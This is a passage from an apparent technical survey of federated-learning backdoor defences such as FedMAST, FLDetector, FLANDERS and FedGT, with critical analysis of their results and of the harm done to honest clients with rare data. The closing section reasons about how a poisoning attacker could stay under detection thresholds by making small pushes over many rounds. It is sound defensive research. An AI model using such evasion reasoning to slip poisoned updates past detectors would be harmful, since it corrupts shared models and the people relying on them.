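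The covariance matrix also appears to matter. When Huang and colleagues instead only divided each metric by its maximum, the two success rates were 25.56% and 62.24%. However, the first rate and the corresponding main-task accuracy match those for Manhattan distance alone to two decimal places. Either the two versions rejected the same clients or one set of results was copied from the other.

### Weighted scores and separate filters

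FeRA, the defence by Obioma and colleagues, combines its metrics with weights and rules instead of a covariance matrix. Most of its evidence comes from how the models behave. The server runs 64 images of its own through each local model, records the activations just before the classifier and subtracts those of the global model. It calculates the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of these differences, $\sigma_i$, and their overall length, $\delta_i$. After standardising both with the median and the interquartile range, it adds them:

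$$s_i=0.6\,\tilde\sigma_i+0.4\,\tilde\delta_i$$

FeRA treats low scores as suspicious. Obioma and colleagues observed that these differences varied less for backdoored models than for honest ones, and they attribute this to the attacker's need for a reliable response to the trigger. The first filter flags a client that meets all of these conditions:

- Its combined score is in the lower half of the round.
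- Its model's cosine similarity to the global model is in the lower half.
- Its highest cosine similarity to any other client's model is in the top 40%.

If the conditions were independent, they would flag 10% of honest clients. The second filter flags a client whose $\sigma_i$ is far above the median. The server multiplies any flagged client's update by 0.1 instead of discarding it, so an honest client flagged by mistake still contributes a little.

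An experiment on CIFAR-10 shows why FeRA needs both filters. The Neurotoxin attack hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, and the first filter alone reduced its success rate from 95.24% to 1.74%. The same filter did not stop Anticipate, an attack that plans for later honest updates. Anticipate's success rate was 95.53%, slightly higher than without a defence, and adding the second filter reduced it to 1.84%. Obioma and colleagues did not test the second filter alone, so it might have been enough against Anticipate.

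They argue that an attacker who keeps one part of the combined score normal will reveal itself in the other, but the two parts can cancel in a weighted sum. A client with $\tilde\sigma_i=2$ and $\tilde\delta_i=-3$ has a combined score of 0, the same as a client that is average on both. If the two values usually rise together in honest clients, the Mahalanobis distance would easily detect this client.

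Adding evidence can also make a combination of statistics less effective. FeRA held the Neurotoxin attack to a success rate of 1.35% when it used activations only from the layer before the classifier. The rate rose to 92.84% when Obioma and colleagues added activations from an early and a middle layer.

### Predicting a client's next update

Comparing a client with its own past has an advantage when clients hold different data, because an honest client may differ from the others in the same way every round. FLDetector, the 2022 defence by Zhang and colleagues, predicts each client's next gradient as

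$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+\hat H^t(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the gradient the client sent in the previous round, and $w_t-w_{t-1}$ is how far the global model has moved since then. The matrix $\hat H^t$ estimates how gradients change as the model moves. The server calculates it from changes in the global model and uses the same estimate for every client.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which moves from 1.0 to 1.5. Two clients have errors with the same curvature, 2, but their best values for the parameter are 3 and −1. Their gradients change from −4 to −3 and from 4 to 5. The prediction adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to each gradient, which is exactly right even though the gradients have opposite signs. A third honest client with a curvature of 4 would change its gradient by 2, so the prediction would be wrong by 1. The prediction error therefore comes from differences in the clients'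 curvature, not from differences in their best parameter values.

The server measures the distance between each prediction and the gradient the client sent, scales the distances to add up to 1, and averages them over ten rounds. If a statistical check suggests more than one group of clients, the server divides the clients into two groups and removes the one with the higher average. It then restarts training without that group, so a false alarm permanently excludes an honest client.

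The prediction formula holds for any smooth training objective, including one with a backdoor, so a malicious client that always trains on the same poisoned data can be as predictable as an honest one. Zhang and colleagues prove that malicious clients have higher expected scores only when they send the exact opposite of their honest gradients and all clients have IID data. A client that multiplies its gradient by 100 is easy to detect because, in the example, its gradient would change by 100 while the prediction allows for a change of 1.

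In the FLDetector experiments, 28% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, with the median of each parameter as the aggregation rule, FLDetector reduced the success rates of three backdoor attacks from 91.2–95.2% to 1.8–2.4%. On handwriting data, it found every malicious client in all the tests, but it also rejected up to 20% of honest ones.

A comparison on the handwriting data suggests that predicting clients' updates can improve detection compared with using update length alone. Under an attack that keeps malicious values within chosen ranges, FLDetector classified every client correctly when the server used the median. Without the curvature term, accuracy fell to 26%. A version that scored clients by the length of their updates reached 8%, because it labelled most honest clients as malicious and missed all the malicious ones.

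Every client took part in every round of these tests, and detection began in round 50. If the server instead samples ten of 100 clients each round, a client's last gradient is about ten rounds old on average, so the prediction must cover a larger change in the model.

### Forecasting all clients together

FLANDERS, the defence that Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, propose, forecasts the local models of all clients at once. The server puts the models from round $t$ into a matrix $\Theta_t$, with a row for each parameter and a column for each client, and predicts

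$$\hat\Theta_t=A\,\Theta_{t-1}B$$

The matrix $A$ describes how parameters influence one another from one round to the next, and $B$ does the same for clients. The server fits both matrices to recent rounds, uses them to forecast each client's model, and keeps the models closest to their forecasts. Before fitting the matrices again, it replaces the rejected models with earlier ones or with the global model.

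To save computation, the server uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters. With 100 clients, $A$ and $B$ still contain 260,000 coefficients, and two rounds of models contain only 100,000 numbers, too few to determine the coefficients uniquely. Gabrielli and colleagues justify the sampling on the grounds that attacks meant to degrade a model should affect all its parameters. However, a backdoor may affect only a few parameters, and their experiments included no backdoors.

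When 20% of clients were malicious, FLANDERS identified them perfectly under three of four attacks. Under the fourth, precision (the share of rejected clients that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious clients that the server rejects) ranged from 13% to 100%, depending on the dataset. Precision and recall are equal in every test, which happens only when the server rejects exactly as many clients as are malicious, so it seems that the filter was given the number of malicious clients.

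FLDetector's precision and recall were about 20% in the same tests, no better than choosing clients at random. But FLDetector needs malicious clients to keep attacking, and Gabrielli and colleagues drew a new set of them every round, so a client's past behaviour was little help in judging whether it was currently malicious.

Both defences need client identities that stay the same across rounds. If FLANDERS has no forecast for a client, it measures the distance to the current global model, which is the length of the update. The experiments included all 100 clients in every round. If the server instead sampled ten per round, on average only one of them would have taken part in the previous round, and the server would judge the other nine by length alone. An attacker who can rejoin under a new name can deliberately get its updates judged this way.

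### How FedMAST scores a round

FedMAST, from Subramanian and colleagues, combines statistics from each round with a record of each client. It starts with 22 features in five families. In the table, the "head" is the final classifier, the "backbone" is the rest of the network, and layers 1 to 4 are blocks of the backbone. The baseline summarises updates from earlier rounds.

| Family | Features |
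|---|---|
| Size and distance | Length of the update; distance from the round's mean update; distance from the baseline; cosine with the round's mean |
| Direction | Cosine with the mean of the other clients; cosine with the baseline; similarity to the mean in how length is divided among layers; agreement with the baseline on the signs in the head |
| Division among layers | Length of the head's update; length of layer 4's update; head relative to the whole; head relative to the backbone; head relative to the whole, multiplied by the highest backbone kurtosis |
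| Spectrum and shape | Spectral entropy of the head; top singular value ratio of the head; skewness of layer 4; kurtosis of layer 3; highest kurtosis in the backbone |
| Consistency across layers | Cosine of layer 4 with the mean; cosine of the head with the mean of the other clients; entropy of the changes across classes; largest entry of layer 4 relative to its length |

The server converts each feature to a robust z-score and calculates three scores per client. For the round score, it averages the two most extreme values in each family of features and takes the highest average. One unusual kurtosis can therefore have less effect than two moderately unusual features. For example, a client with values of 10 and 1 scores 5.5, while a client with two values of 6 scores 6. But when layer 3 has the highest kurtosis in the backbone, the same measurement counts as two features.

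The second score uses four "squeeze pairs". Subramanian and colleagues expect an attacker who suppresses one feature of a pair to disturb the other. One pair, for example, consists of the head's size relative to the backbone and the highest backbone kurtosis. The score is the highest value over the four pairs of

$$\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$$

The paper describes this as a test of whether related features remain coherent, but the formula contains no covariance. It gives clients A and B from the earlier example the same score, 2.1. It can flag two moderately high values, but not two values that are ordinary separately and unusual in combination.

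The third score compares a client's z-scores with those of previously accepted updates. In the main experiments, those updates came from 50 rounds without an attack.

For each score, the server sets a threshold at the median plus three scaled median absolute deviations. It normally rejects a client whose scores exceed at least two of the three thresholds. The three scores are not independent, because they all use the same 22 features.

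### Accumulating small changes with their sign

A separate test follows the spectrum of layers 2, 3 and 4 over time. The server standardises the top singular value ratio and the spectral entropy of each layer, averages the three ratios and the three entropies, and calculates

$$s=-\bar z_{\text{ratio}}+\bar z_{\text{entropy}} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{new}}=0.7\,D_{\text{old}}+0.3\,s$$

The value $D$ changes only when the client takes part. Once the client has taken part five times, the server flags it if $D$ is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of clients with enough history.

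A positive $s$ means that the client's changes are spread over more patterns than usual. FedMAST therefore looks for backdoors that flatten the spectrum, contrary to the idea that a backdoor adds one dominant pattern. It never flags a client for drifting towards a more concentrated spectrum.

Keeping the sign makes small shifts easier to detect. Suppose $s$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for honest clients and 1 for malicious ones, and varies independently between appearances. In the long run, the running average keeps the gap of 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.42, so the groups are 2.4 standard deviations apart. If the server took absolute values first, the means would be 0.80 and 1.17, only about 1.5 standard deviations of the honest clients' average apart. Honest clients whose data always produce a flatter spectrum would accumulate a high $D$ either way.

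### Containment

FedMAST also limits the damage when its detection is uncertain. The server tries to split the clients into two clusters. If one cluster is clearly closer to the historical baseline, the server keeps it, even if it is smaller, and drops the other. The server treats the round as suspicious if it makes such a split, flags a client for spectral drift, or finds that the accepted updates are further from the baseline than the rejected ones.

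In an ordinary round, the server averages the accepted updates. In a suspicious round, it instead takes the median of each parameter over the accepted updates and does not add the round to its history. Depending on the attack, it used the median in 56% to 100% of the rounds in which the attack was active.

### Results on six attacks

The main experiments use the CIFAR-10 setting from the 2026 baselines, which trains a small ResNet for 200 rounds with ten clients per round. The Dirichlet parameter is 0.9, so clients' data differ only moderately. Constrain and Scale, an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, trains malicious models to avoid looking anomalous. All values in the table are percentages except the number of malicious clients. Success rates and main-task accuracy are averages over the last 100 rounds.

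| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Malicious updates accepted | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate | Lowest success rate with another defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale | 1 | 3.50 | 94.58 | 2.63 | 85.72 (Trimmed-Mean) |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.00 | 94.52 | 1.10 | 94.37 (Trimmed-Mean) |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 0.00 | 94.46 | 1.01 | 99.97 (Multi-Krum) |
| LGA | 3 | 7.73 | 95.76 | 1.61 | 94.69 (FLAME) |
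| DBA | 4 | 0.00 | 94.36 | 0.93 | 89.52 (FLAME) |
| 3DFed | 3 | 0.00 | 94.01 | 1.17 | 85.34 (FLAME) |

FedMAST was far more effective than every other defence in the comparison, but it rejected 4% to 24% of honest updates. It added 9.1% to the running time, or about 2.7 seconds per round, though singular values would take longer to compute for a larger model.

The defence weakened as the number of LGA clients grew. With one or two malicious clients in ten, the attack success rate stayed below 1.3%. With five, it averaged 8.15% and reached 14.32% in the final round.

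### Which evidence caught which attack

Subramanian and colleagues also report the share of malicious updates that exceeded each threshold, before any votes. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Spectral drift | History | Squeeze pairs | Round score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGA | 89.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Neurotoxin | 74.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Constrain and Scale | 64.5 | 85.5 | 90.5 | 86.5 |
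| DBA | 34.6 | 95.4 | 77.9 | 95.6 |
| BC-Layers | 28.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3DFed | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Spectral drift flagged 89.0% of LGA's updates, while each of the other three scores flagged at most 1.8%. The pattern was reversed for 3DFed. No single score detects all six attacks, and this is the paper's best argument for combining different kinds of evidence. However, the other three scores give such similar results that FedMAST seems to have two main sources of evidence rather than four.

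The ablations, in which Subramanian and colleagues removed parts of the defence, support this reading.

| Attack | Version | Attack success rate | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGA | Full FedMAST | 1.18 | 99.67 | 23.00 |
| LGA | No spectral drift | 24.14 | 29.63 | 24.97 |
| LGA | Drift features added to the other 22 | 25.91 | 23.87 | 23.65 |
| LGA | No stored history | 5.70 | 67.49 | 18.17 |
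| Constrain and Scale | Full FedMAST | 1.50 | 99.00 | 18.33 |
| Constrain and Scale | No squeeze pairs | 1.82 | 92.00 | 22.22 |
| DBA | Full FedMAST | 1.09 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| DBA | No history score | 1.07 | 100.00 | 9.10 |

Without spectral drift, FedMAST rejected LGA's updates only slightly more often than honest ones. Adding the same spectral measurements to the ordinary features did not help, because the ordinary scores discard the sign and use only one round at a time. Removing the squeeze pairs or the history score had little effect on the backdoor, but either change made the server reject honest updates more often.

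The full version's 99.67% in this table is higher than its 92.27% over the whole LGA run. The ablation figures are consistent with a window of 100 rounds in which one of 300 malicious updates got through. Over the whole run, 42 of 543 got through, including every malicious update in five of the rounds. The drift test can't act on a client until it has appeared five times, so those five rounds may have been the test's starting period. If so, the same three clients probably attacked in every round, which would make the experiment easier than one in which attackers return every tenth round.

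The ablations do not show how much of FedMAST's protection comes from detecting malicious updates and how much from limiting the effect of those it accepts. When FedMAST ran without spectral drift, nearly 30% of the accepted LGA updates were malicious, yet the backdoor worked on only 24.14% of triggered images. With FLAME, the malicious share was smaller, but the backdoor's success rate was 94.69%. The median and the shorter window may each explain part of the difference. No experiment keeps FedMAST's detection but replaces the median with an average, or uses the median without detection.

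### Limits of the comparison

The 50 attack-free rounds give FedMAST a strong advantage, since a real server may not know that any period was free of attacks. In one test without them, a Constrain and Scale client attacked from the first round. FedMAST accepted its first two updates, which gave the backdoor a success rate of about 20%, and rejected the next 98. This is encouraging, but this attack can be detected within a single round. Subramanian and colleagues did not report the same test for LGA, whose detection depends most on each client's record.

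The FedMAST evaluation compares it with a different defence depending on the attack, chosen to suit that attack. The only competing defence is Trimmed-Mean for Neurotoxin and for Constrain and Scale, and Multi-Krum for BC-Layers. The comparison includes no other defence that combines many statistics or follows clients over time, such as MESAS, FeRA or FLDetector, so the margins in the table do not show that FedMAST is better than these.

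The main experiments also use one small model, which had probably been trained beforehand. In an LGA run with more varied client data, its accuracy was already 95.74% before the attack, which normally began in round 20. By comparison, the ResNet-18 in the FeRA paper reached 92.16% on IID data without an attack, and a standard ResNet-18 is about 40 times as large as the small model. When a model is almost fully trained, honest updates tend to be small, which can make malicious ones easier to see. Tests on two handwriting datasets gave attack success rates below 0.3%, but Subramanian and colleagues call for tests with larger models, other kinds of data and longer attacks.

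The spread reported with each result is the variation between rounds of one run, not between repeated runs. For LGA with three malicious clients, the paper gives average success rates of 1.18%, 1.61% and 3.14% in different experiments. These differences are small compared with the gap to FLAME but larger than the effect of removing the squeeze pairs.

### The contribution of skewness and kurtosis

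No ablation removes skewness or kurtosis, or uses them alone. The strongest individual result, detecting LGA, came from tracking singular values over time. The other attacks exceeded thresholds that depend on all 22 features, and the paper does not report which features were responsible.

Update size is a plausible alternative explanation. Honest clients trained with learning rates between 0.003 and 0.005, while the listed rates for malicious clients in Constrain and Scale, BC-Layers, LGA and DBA were between 0.01 and 0.1. A higher rate does not always produce a longer update, because some attacks adjust their updates after training, and LGA did not trigger the size features despite its higher rate. Still, comparing the method with a simple length check would have shown how much the other features added.

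The closest thing to evidence about kurtosis comes from Subramanian and colleagues, who ranked all 231 possible feature pairs by how well they separated honest from malicious updates, this time using a covariance matrix. For 3DFed, the pair that includes backbone kurtosis was the best of the four squeeze pairs and ranked above 90.5% of all pairs. The best of four pairs chosen at random would rank above 84% of all pairs half the time, so this result is only modestly better than chance. Most of the separation could also come from the pair's other feature, the head's size relative to the backbone.

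For Constrain and Scale, Neurotoxin and DBA, the best squeeze pair combined distance from the baseline with the length of layer 4's update. Neither is a higher-order statistic. Rerunning the six attacks without the four features that contain skewness or kurtosis would show whether FedMAST needs them.

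## Unusual honest clients, privacy noise and hidden updates

The defences described so far all reject some honest clients, often the same few. Privacy measures also make detection harder, because differential privacy adds noise to updates and secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server.

### How honest clients come to stand out

An update tends to be large when the model still has much to learn from a client's data. By the earlier formula for the last layer's biases, a rare image whose correct class the model gives a probability of 0.20 changes that class's bias 16 times as much as a common image given 0.95. A client with many rare images may therefore send a large update whose biggest changes are in a few outputs, and a backdoor update can look the same.

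Differences in training have a similar effect. Honest clients in the FedMAST experiments used learning rates from 0.003 to 0.005 and made one to three passes over their data, so the product of the two ranged from 0.003 to 0.015. If every step had the same gradient, one honest update could be five times as long as another, even with identical data. Clients with more images also take more steps in each pass.

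### Detection rates as clients' data diverge

In the *Coward* experiment described earlier, the malicious client's update was slightly short and pointed in an unremarkable direction, while some honest clients stood out. *Coward* also measured how much this affects existing defences. Each round had ten clients, one of which was malicious and used the same learning rate as the honest clients. The table gives the results in percent. A smaller α means clients' data differ more.

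| Images | α | Malicious rejected by Multi-Krum | Honest rejected by Multi-Krum | Malicious rejected by FLAME | Honest rejected by FLAME | Attack success rate with FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 93.5 | 34.1 | 99.0 | 33.4 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 62.0 | 37.6 | 69.0 | 36.8 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 57.5 | 38.1 | 62.0 | 37.5 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 98.0 | 22.4 | 97.0 | 22.6 | 1.1 |
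| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 96.0 | 22.7 | 95.0 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 33.1 | 5.0 | 32.8 | 81.6 |

With one malicious and nine honest clients, these rates imply that both defences rejected about four clients per round on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100 at every value of α, although which clients they rejected changed. Rejecting three of ten clients at random would catch the malicious one 30% of the time. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.3, Multi-Krum caught it 2% of the time and FLAME 5%, so by their measures the malicious client looked more normal than most honest ones.

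*Coward* proposes a test in which the server trains the global model, before sending it out, to give a chosen response to marked images unrelated to the task. The server then rejects clients whose training erased this response, because a new backdoor tends to overwrite an old one. In the same comparison, this test caught at least 98% of malicious updates at every α. But honest clients with very lopsided data sometimes erase the response too. As α fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of honest updates rejected rose from 3.9% to 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9% to 8.6% on CIFAR-100.

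### Honest updates can be lopsided as a group

Many defences trust the densest group of updates, assuming that honest updates gather around their average. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption with no attacker present. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, trained for 200 rounds and drew two-dimensional maps of the updates from six of those rounds. A dense group of honest updates lay to one side of the honest average, and the other honest updates were scattered further away. Other datasets gave similar maps.

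A defence that favours the dense group therefore pulls the model away from the honest average and gives the least weight to honest clients outside the group. Liu and colleagues call this pattern gradient skew, meaning how updates are spread across clients, not the skewness of the values within one update. The maps suggest that honest updates are lopsided but don't show by how much, because they were made with locally linear embedding, which is designed to keep neighbouring updates together but does not preserve the distances between them.

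Rules that treat both sides of the median alike make more mistakes when a statistic is skewed. About 0.3% of values from a normal distribution have a robust z-score above 3 or below −3. For an exponential distribution, which has one long tail, the figure is 5.9%, and all of these values are in that tail.

MESAS is especially prone to rejecting unusual honest clients because its tests check for asymmetry around the median. Suppose 15 honest clients have evenly spaced values from 1.00 to 1.14 for some metric, while five honest hospitals with a different scanner have values from 1.50 to 1.54. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.018, which is below the 0.03 significance level MESAS uses when data differ across clients, so the server would cluster the values and reject all five hospitals. The result would be the same if the five clients were malicious.

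### The clients FedMAST kept rejecting

FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates across its six main experiments, but it rejected 69.2% of those from five of the 100 clients. These five made up 6.5% of honest appearances and 33.2% of rejections of honest updates, so the rate for the other clients was about 9.6%. Each of the five appeared roughly 125 times. If rejections were independent and equally likely for every client, a client's rate over that many appearances would typically vary by only about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain a rate of 69.2%.

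Subramanian and colleagues checked one LGA run with α = 0.3 and found no sign that an unusual mix of labels caused the server to reject some honest clients' updates more often than others'. In that run, the server rejected 82.98% of the updates from five honest clients and 19.00% of those from other honest clients. The most common class made up 43.3% of the five clients' images on average, compared with 45.9% for the whole population, and their labels were spread over the classes about as evenly as everyone else's.

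Something else must have made these clients stand out. They may have held more images than other clients, or harder ones. If each client kept the same learning rate and number of passes throughout the run, those settings could also be responsible. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

FedMAST still rejected many honest updates when the clients' data was more alike. With α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it rejected between 24.36% and 29.37% of honest updates under LGA, and the five clients it rejected most often had 81.8% to 92.6% of their updates rejected. In the main LGA experiment, it rejected every malicious update and accepted every honest one in only 9.39% of the rounds with attackers, compared with 98.86% for DBA. The number of mistakes therefore depends heavily on the attack as well as on the clients.

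Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the defence to each client. This could help an honest client that is always unusual in the same way. But if a client is malicious from the beginning, calibration would make its attack look normal.

### Most flagged clients can be honest

Suppose that four of 100 clients are malicious and that a defence flags 95% of malicious clients and 13.5% of honest ones. On average it flags 3.8 malicious clients and almost 13 honest ones, so the honest share of flagged clients is

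$$\frac{96\times0.135}{96\times0.135+4\times0.95}\approx77\%$$

Honest clients outnumber malicious ones by 24 to one. With the 95% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 4% for at least half of the flagged clients to be malicious.

Discarding one update on this evidence may be reasonable, since an honest client can contribute again later. Excluding a client permanently, as FLDetector does, requires better evidence. The server could exclude a client only after flagging it several times in a row, but this helps less if the same honest clients keep getting flagged. The table compares two cases with the same average false positive rate. In the first, every honest client has a 13.5% chance of being flagged each time. In the second, five honest clients have a 69.2% chance and the other 91 have a 10.4% chance.

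| Consecutive flags | Honest share of flagged clients, equal risk | Honest share of flagged clients, unequal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 33% | 48% |
| 3 | 6% | 34% |

After three flags, about one in 16 of the remaining suspects is honest in the first case, compared with one in three in the second. The average false positive rate doesn't show this difference, so a paper that proposes excluding clients should also report how false positives are distributed among clients.

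### The cost to people with rare data

Main-task accuracy may barely reflect this harm. In the LGA run with α = 0.3, it fell only from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% in the final round, even though FedMAST rejected most updates from five honest clients. One likely reason is that all the clients' images came from the same collection, so other clients held similar ones. By contrast, a hospital that treats a rare disease may have data that no other client can supply.

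A large drop in accuracy for a small group of users barely changes the average. If accuracy fell from 95% to 55% for 1% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points.

Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in the field. One harm they list is that security measures can misclassify underrepresented clients as adversaries. A server usually has no demographic information about its clients, so it cannot easily check whether a defence rejects one group more often than another. Some systems also reward clients for their estimated contributions, so a rejected client could lose payment as well as influence on the model.

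The usual experiments measure these harms poorly, because a rare class in a standard dataset is a weak substitute for a group of people whose data are rare. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers evaluated their methods on data from the field where they would be used. Most divided standard datasets among simulated clients, as the backdoor experiments with CIFAR-10 do.

Methods that help clients the model serves badly can conflict with detection. In $q$-fair federated learning, a client multiplies its update by $F^q$, where $F$ is its loss, a measure of how badly the model performs on its data. A client with a loss of 2.0 multiplies its update by four times as much as a client with a loss of 0.5 when $q=1$, and by 16 times as much when $q=2$. A limit on update length would remove the extra weight that the method is meant to give.

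*FUSE* (2026) addresses this by examining an update's composition as well as its size. The server uses a small labelled dataset to help aggregate the updates. If clients differ only in how common each class is, an honest update is approximately a weighted sum of one reference direction per class, with no negative weights. Fairness scaling changes the total of the weights but not their signs. The defence rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest updates from high-loss clients, and its accuracy under the worst attack was 3.9 to 30.1 points higher than the strongest competitor's. Neither result measures backdoor success. The assumption that clients differ only in class frequency excludes clients whose examples of a class look different from everyone else's, and these clients are among those that most need protection.

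### Differential privacy

Updates can reveal information about the data behind them, and differential privacy limits how much. It requires that adding or removing one record has little effect on the probability of any output. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that are the same except for one record. Then for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ \delta+e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

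Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. With $\epsilon=1$, one record can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

In the standard method for training neural networks this way, a client first calculates a separate gradient for each example in a batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit $C$. No single example can then have a large effect. The client adds up the shortened gradients, adds random normal noise to every parameter and divides by the batch size $b$:

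$$\hat g=\frac1b\left(\sum_{x}\bar g(x)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_m^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here $\bar g(x)$ is the shortened gradient for example $x$, and $\sigma_m$ sets the amount of noise.

In a model with $d$ parameters, the noise has length about $\sigma_mC\sqrt d/b$, while the average of the shortened gradients has length at most $C$. With 270,000 parameters, a batch of 64 and $\sigma_m=1$, the noise in a single step is at least eight times as long as this average. Two clients with identical gradients would then send results with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.015. Over many steps, the gradients tend to add up while the noise partly cancels, so a finished update contains relatively less noise. Honest updates are still further apart than they would be without the noise.

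The noise also hides the shape of an update. In an earlier example, a concentrated change raised the kurtosis of one layer from 3 to 27. If the noise has $r$ times the standard deviation of that layer's changes, the kurtosis becomes

$$3+\frac{24}{(1+r^2)^2}$$

The kurtosis is 3.24 for $r=3$ and 3.002 for $r=10$. In a layer with 100,000 parameters, chance alone moves the kurtosis by about 0.015, so the change could still be visible with the smaller amount of noise ($r=3$) but not with the larger.

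Li and colleagues tested six existing defences, including FLAME, MESAS and FreqFed. When all clients added privacy noise, several of the defences discarded honest and malicious updates almost indiscriminately. The noise weakens a backdoor, but the study shows that a server cannot rely on it to stop one.

The effect of privacy noise on detection depends largely on who adds it. If the server adds it after checking the updates, the statistics are as informative as they would be without noise. But clients must then trust the server with their unprotected updates, which some privacy schemes are designed to avoid.

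### Secure aggregation

In one common form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random number for each parameter. One client adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 2, 5 and 3. A and B agree on the number 10, A and C on −4, and B and C on 7. The first client in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it. A sends 2 + 10 − 4 = 8, B sends 5 − 10 + 7 = 2, and C sends 3 + 4 − 7 = 0. The server adds these up and gets 10, the correct total, but it can't tell from the three messages what each client contributed. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and must also handle clients that drop out.

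This rules out most of the statistics in the previous sections. The server cannot calculate a client's kurtosis, singular values or sign counts, compare two clients, or keep a record of one client's updates. It can still examine the sum, but summing weakens the evidence and does not show which client is responsible. If 15 independent updates have equal variance in some layer, and one has a kurtosis of 27 while the others have 3, their sum has a kurtosis of only 3.1.

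Special protocols can recover some information. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reveals the distances between clients' updates, which is enough to run Multi-Krum. It is unclear whether the distances leak anything else about the clients. Distances are also the kind of evidence that attackers have learned to match, and the protocol does not recover the moments or spectra of individual updates.

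### Testing clients in groups

Xhemrishi and colleagues propose a compromise based on group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people without testing everyone separately. The server places clients in overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation within each one, so it can inspect only each group's combined model. It tests these combined models and uses the results to infer which clients are probably malicious.

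For example, one group might contain clients 1, 2 and 4, and another clients 2, 3 and 5. If the first test is positive and the second negative, clients 2, 3 and 5 are probably honest, which leaves clients 1 and 4 as suspects. Distinguishing between them would require testing more groups. Since tests can be wrong, FedGT estimates how likely each client is to be malicious.

The main experiments used 15 clients in eight groups of four. The server tested the groups in only one round, and that round required about twice the communication of ordinary secure aggregation. The loss of privacy lasts longer, because the server can combine what it learned from different groups. With these groups, it can never isolate the sum of fewer than four clients' models, so clients have the same protection as under secure aggregation among four clients instead of 15.

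On CIFAR-10, five malicious clients relabelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the global model classified nearly 40% of horses as deer. One version of FedGT reduced this to 18.32%, and another, which allows more false alarms, reduced it to 5.32%. A competing method that also works with secure aggregation, but cannot identify clients, reduced it to 25.16%.

Five malicious clients are close to the limit for these groups. The design allows up to a 20% chance that every group contains at least one malicious client, and if all eight tests are positive, FedGT flags every client.

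Unusual honest clients caused mistakes here too. On images of skin lesions, which the researchers divided among clients partly by imaging system, 19.53% of group tests were wrong, compared with 9.16% on CIFAR-10. The attack relabelled melanomas as moles. FedGT did better against it than a perfect filter that removed only the malicious clients, because some honest clients' data also biased the model towards particular labels. Rejecting an honest client can therefore improve the measured result. In another test on the same images, with an attack meant to lower overall accuracy, the version with more false alarms performed poorly when three or more clients were malicious.

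None of these attacks used a trigger. The server tested each group's model on 100 labelled images and looked for poor performance, such as failing to recognise horses. A backdoored model performs normally on such images, so this test would probably miss it. FedGT can use other tests, and summing four updates dilutes the evidence less than summing a full round. In the kurtosis example, the sum of four updates would have a kurtosis of 4.5 instead of 3.1. But Xhemrishi and colleagues did not try such statistics, and their largest experiment had 30 clients. The computation needed to identify malicious clients grows exponentially with the number of groups, so FedGT would need a faster approximation to handle thousands of phones.

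## Whether an attacker who knows the statistics can still pass

Defences that combine many statistics rely on an argument with four premises:

1. A working backdoor needs a parameter change that survives averaging with honest updates.
2. That change moves at least one measured statistic outside the range of honest clients.
3. An attacker who brings one statistic back into range pushes another out of it.
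4. The server knows the honest range well enough to notice.

If all four are true, an update that passes every check can carry only a weak backdoor.

### A change that survives averaging

Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that a malicious client must change at least some parameters significantly, because otherwise the average follows the honest majority. Their argument holds for the total change over training, but it sets no minimum for a single update.

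Suppose a backdoor works once the global model has moved a distance $s$ in some direction, and honest training undoes a share $r$ of that shift every round. If $m$ of $n$ clients each push the model by $\delta$ in that direction every round, the shift stops growing when gains and losses balance:

$$\frac{m}{n}\,\delta=rs \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta=\frac{nrs}{m}$$

One client among ten needs a push of $10s$ to produce the full shift $s$ in a single round. If honest training undoes 2% of the shift per round, a client that takes part in every round can eventually reach $s$ with pushes slightly larger than $0.2s$, about one fiftieth of the size. If honest training undoes half the shift each round, the client still needs pushes of $5s$, so spreading the attack over many rounds helps little.

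The server can also collect evidence over many rounds, but small pushes make this slow. If a statistic shifts in proportion to the size of the push, and the noise is independent between rounds, a client whose push is one fiftieth as large must appear in 2,500 times as many rounds before the server can detect it with the same confidence.

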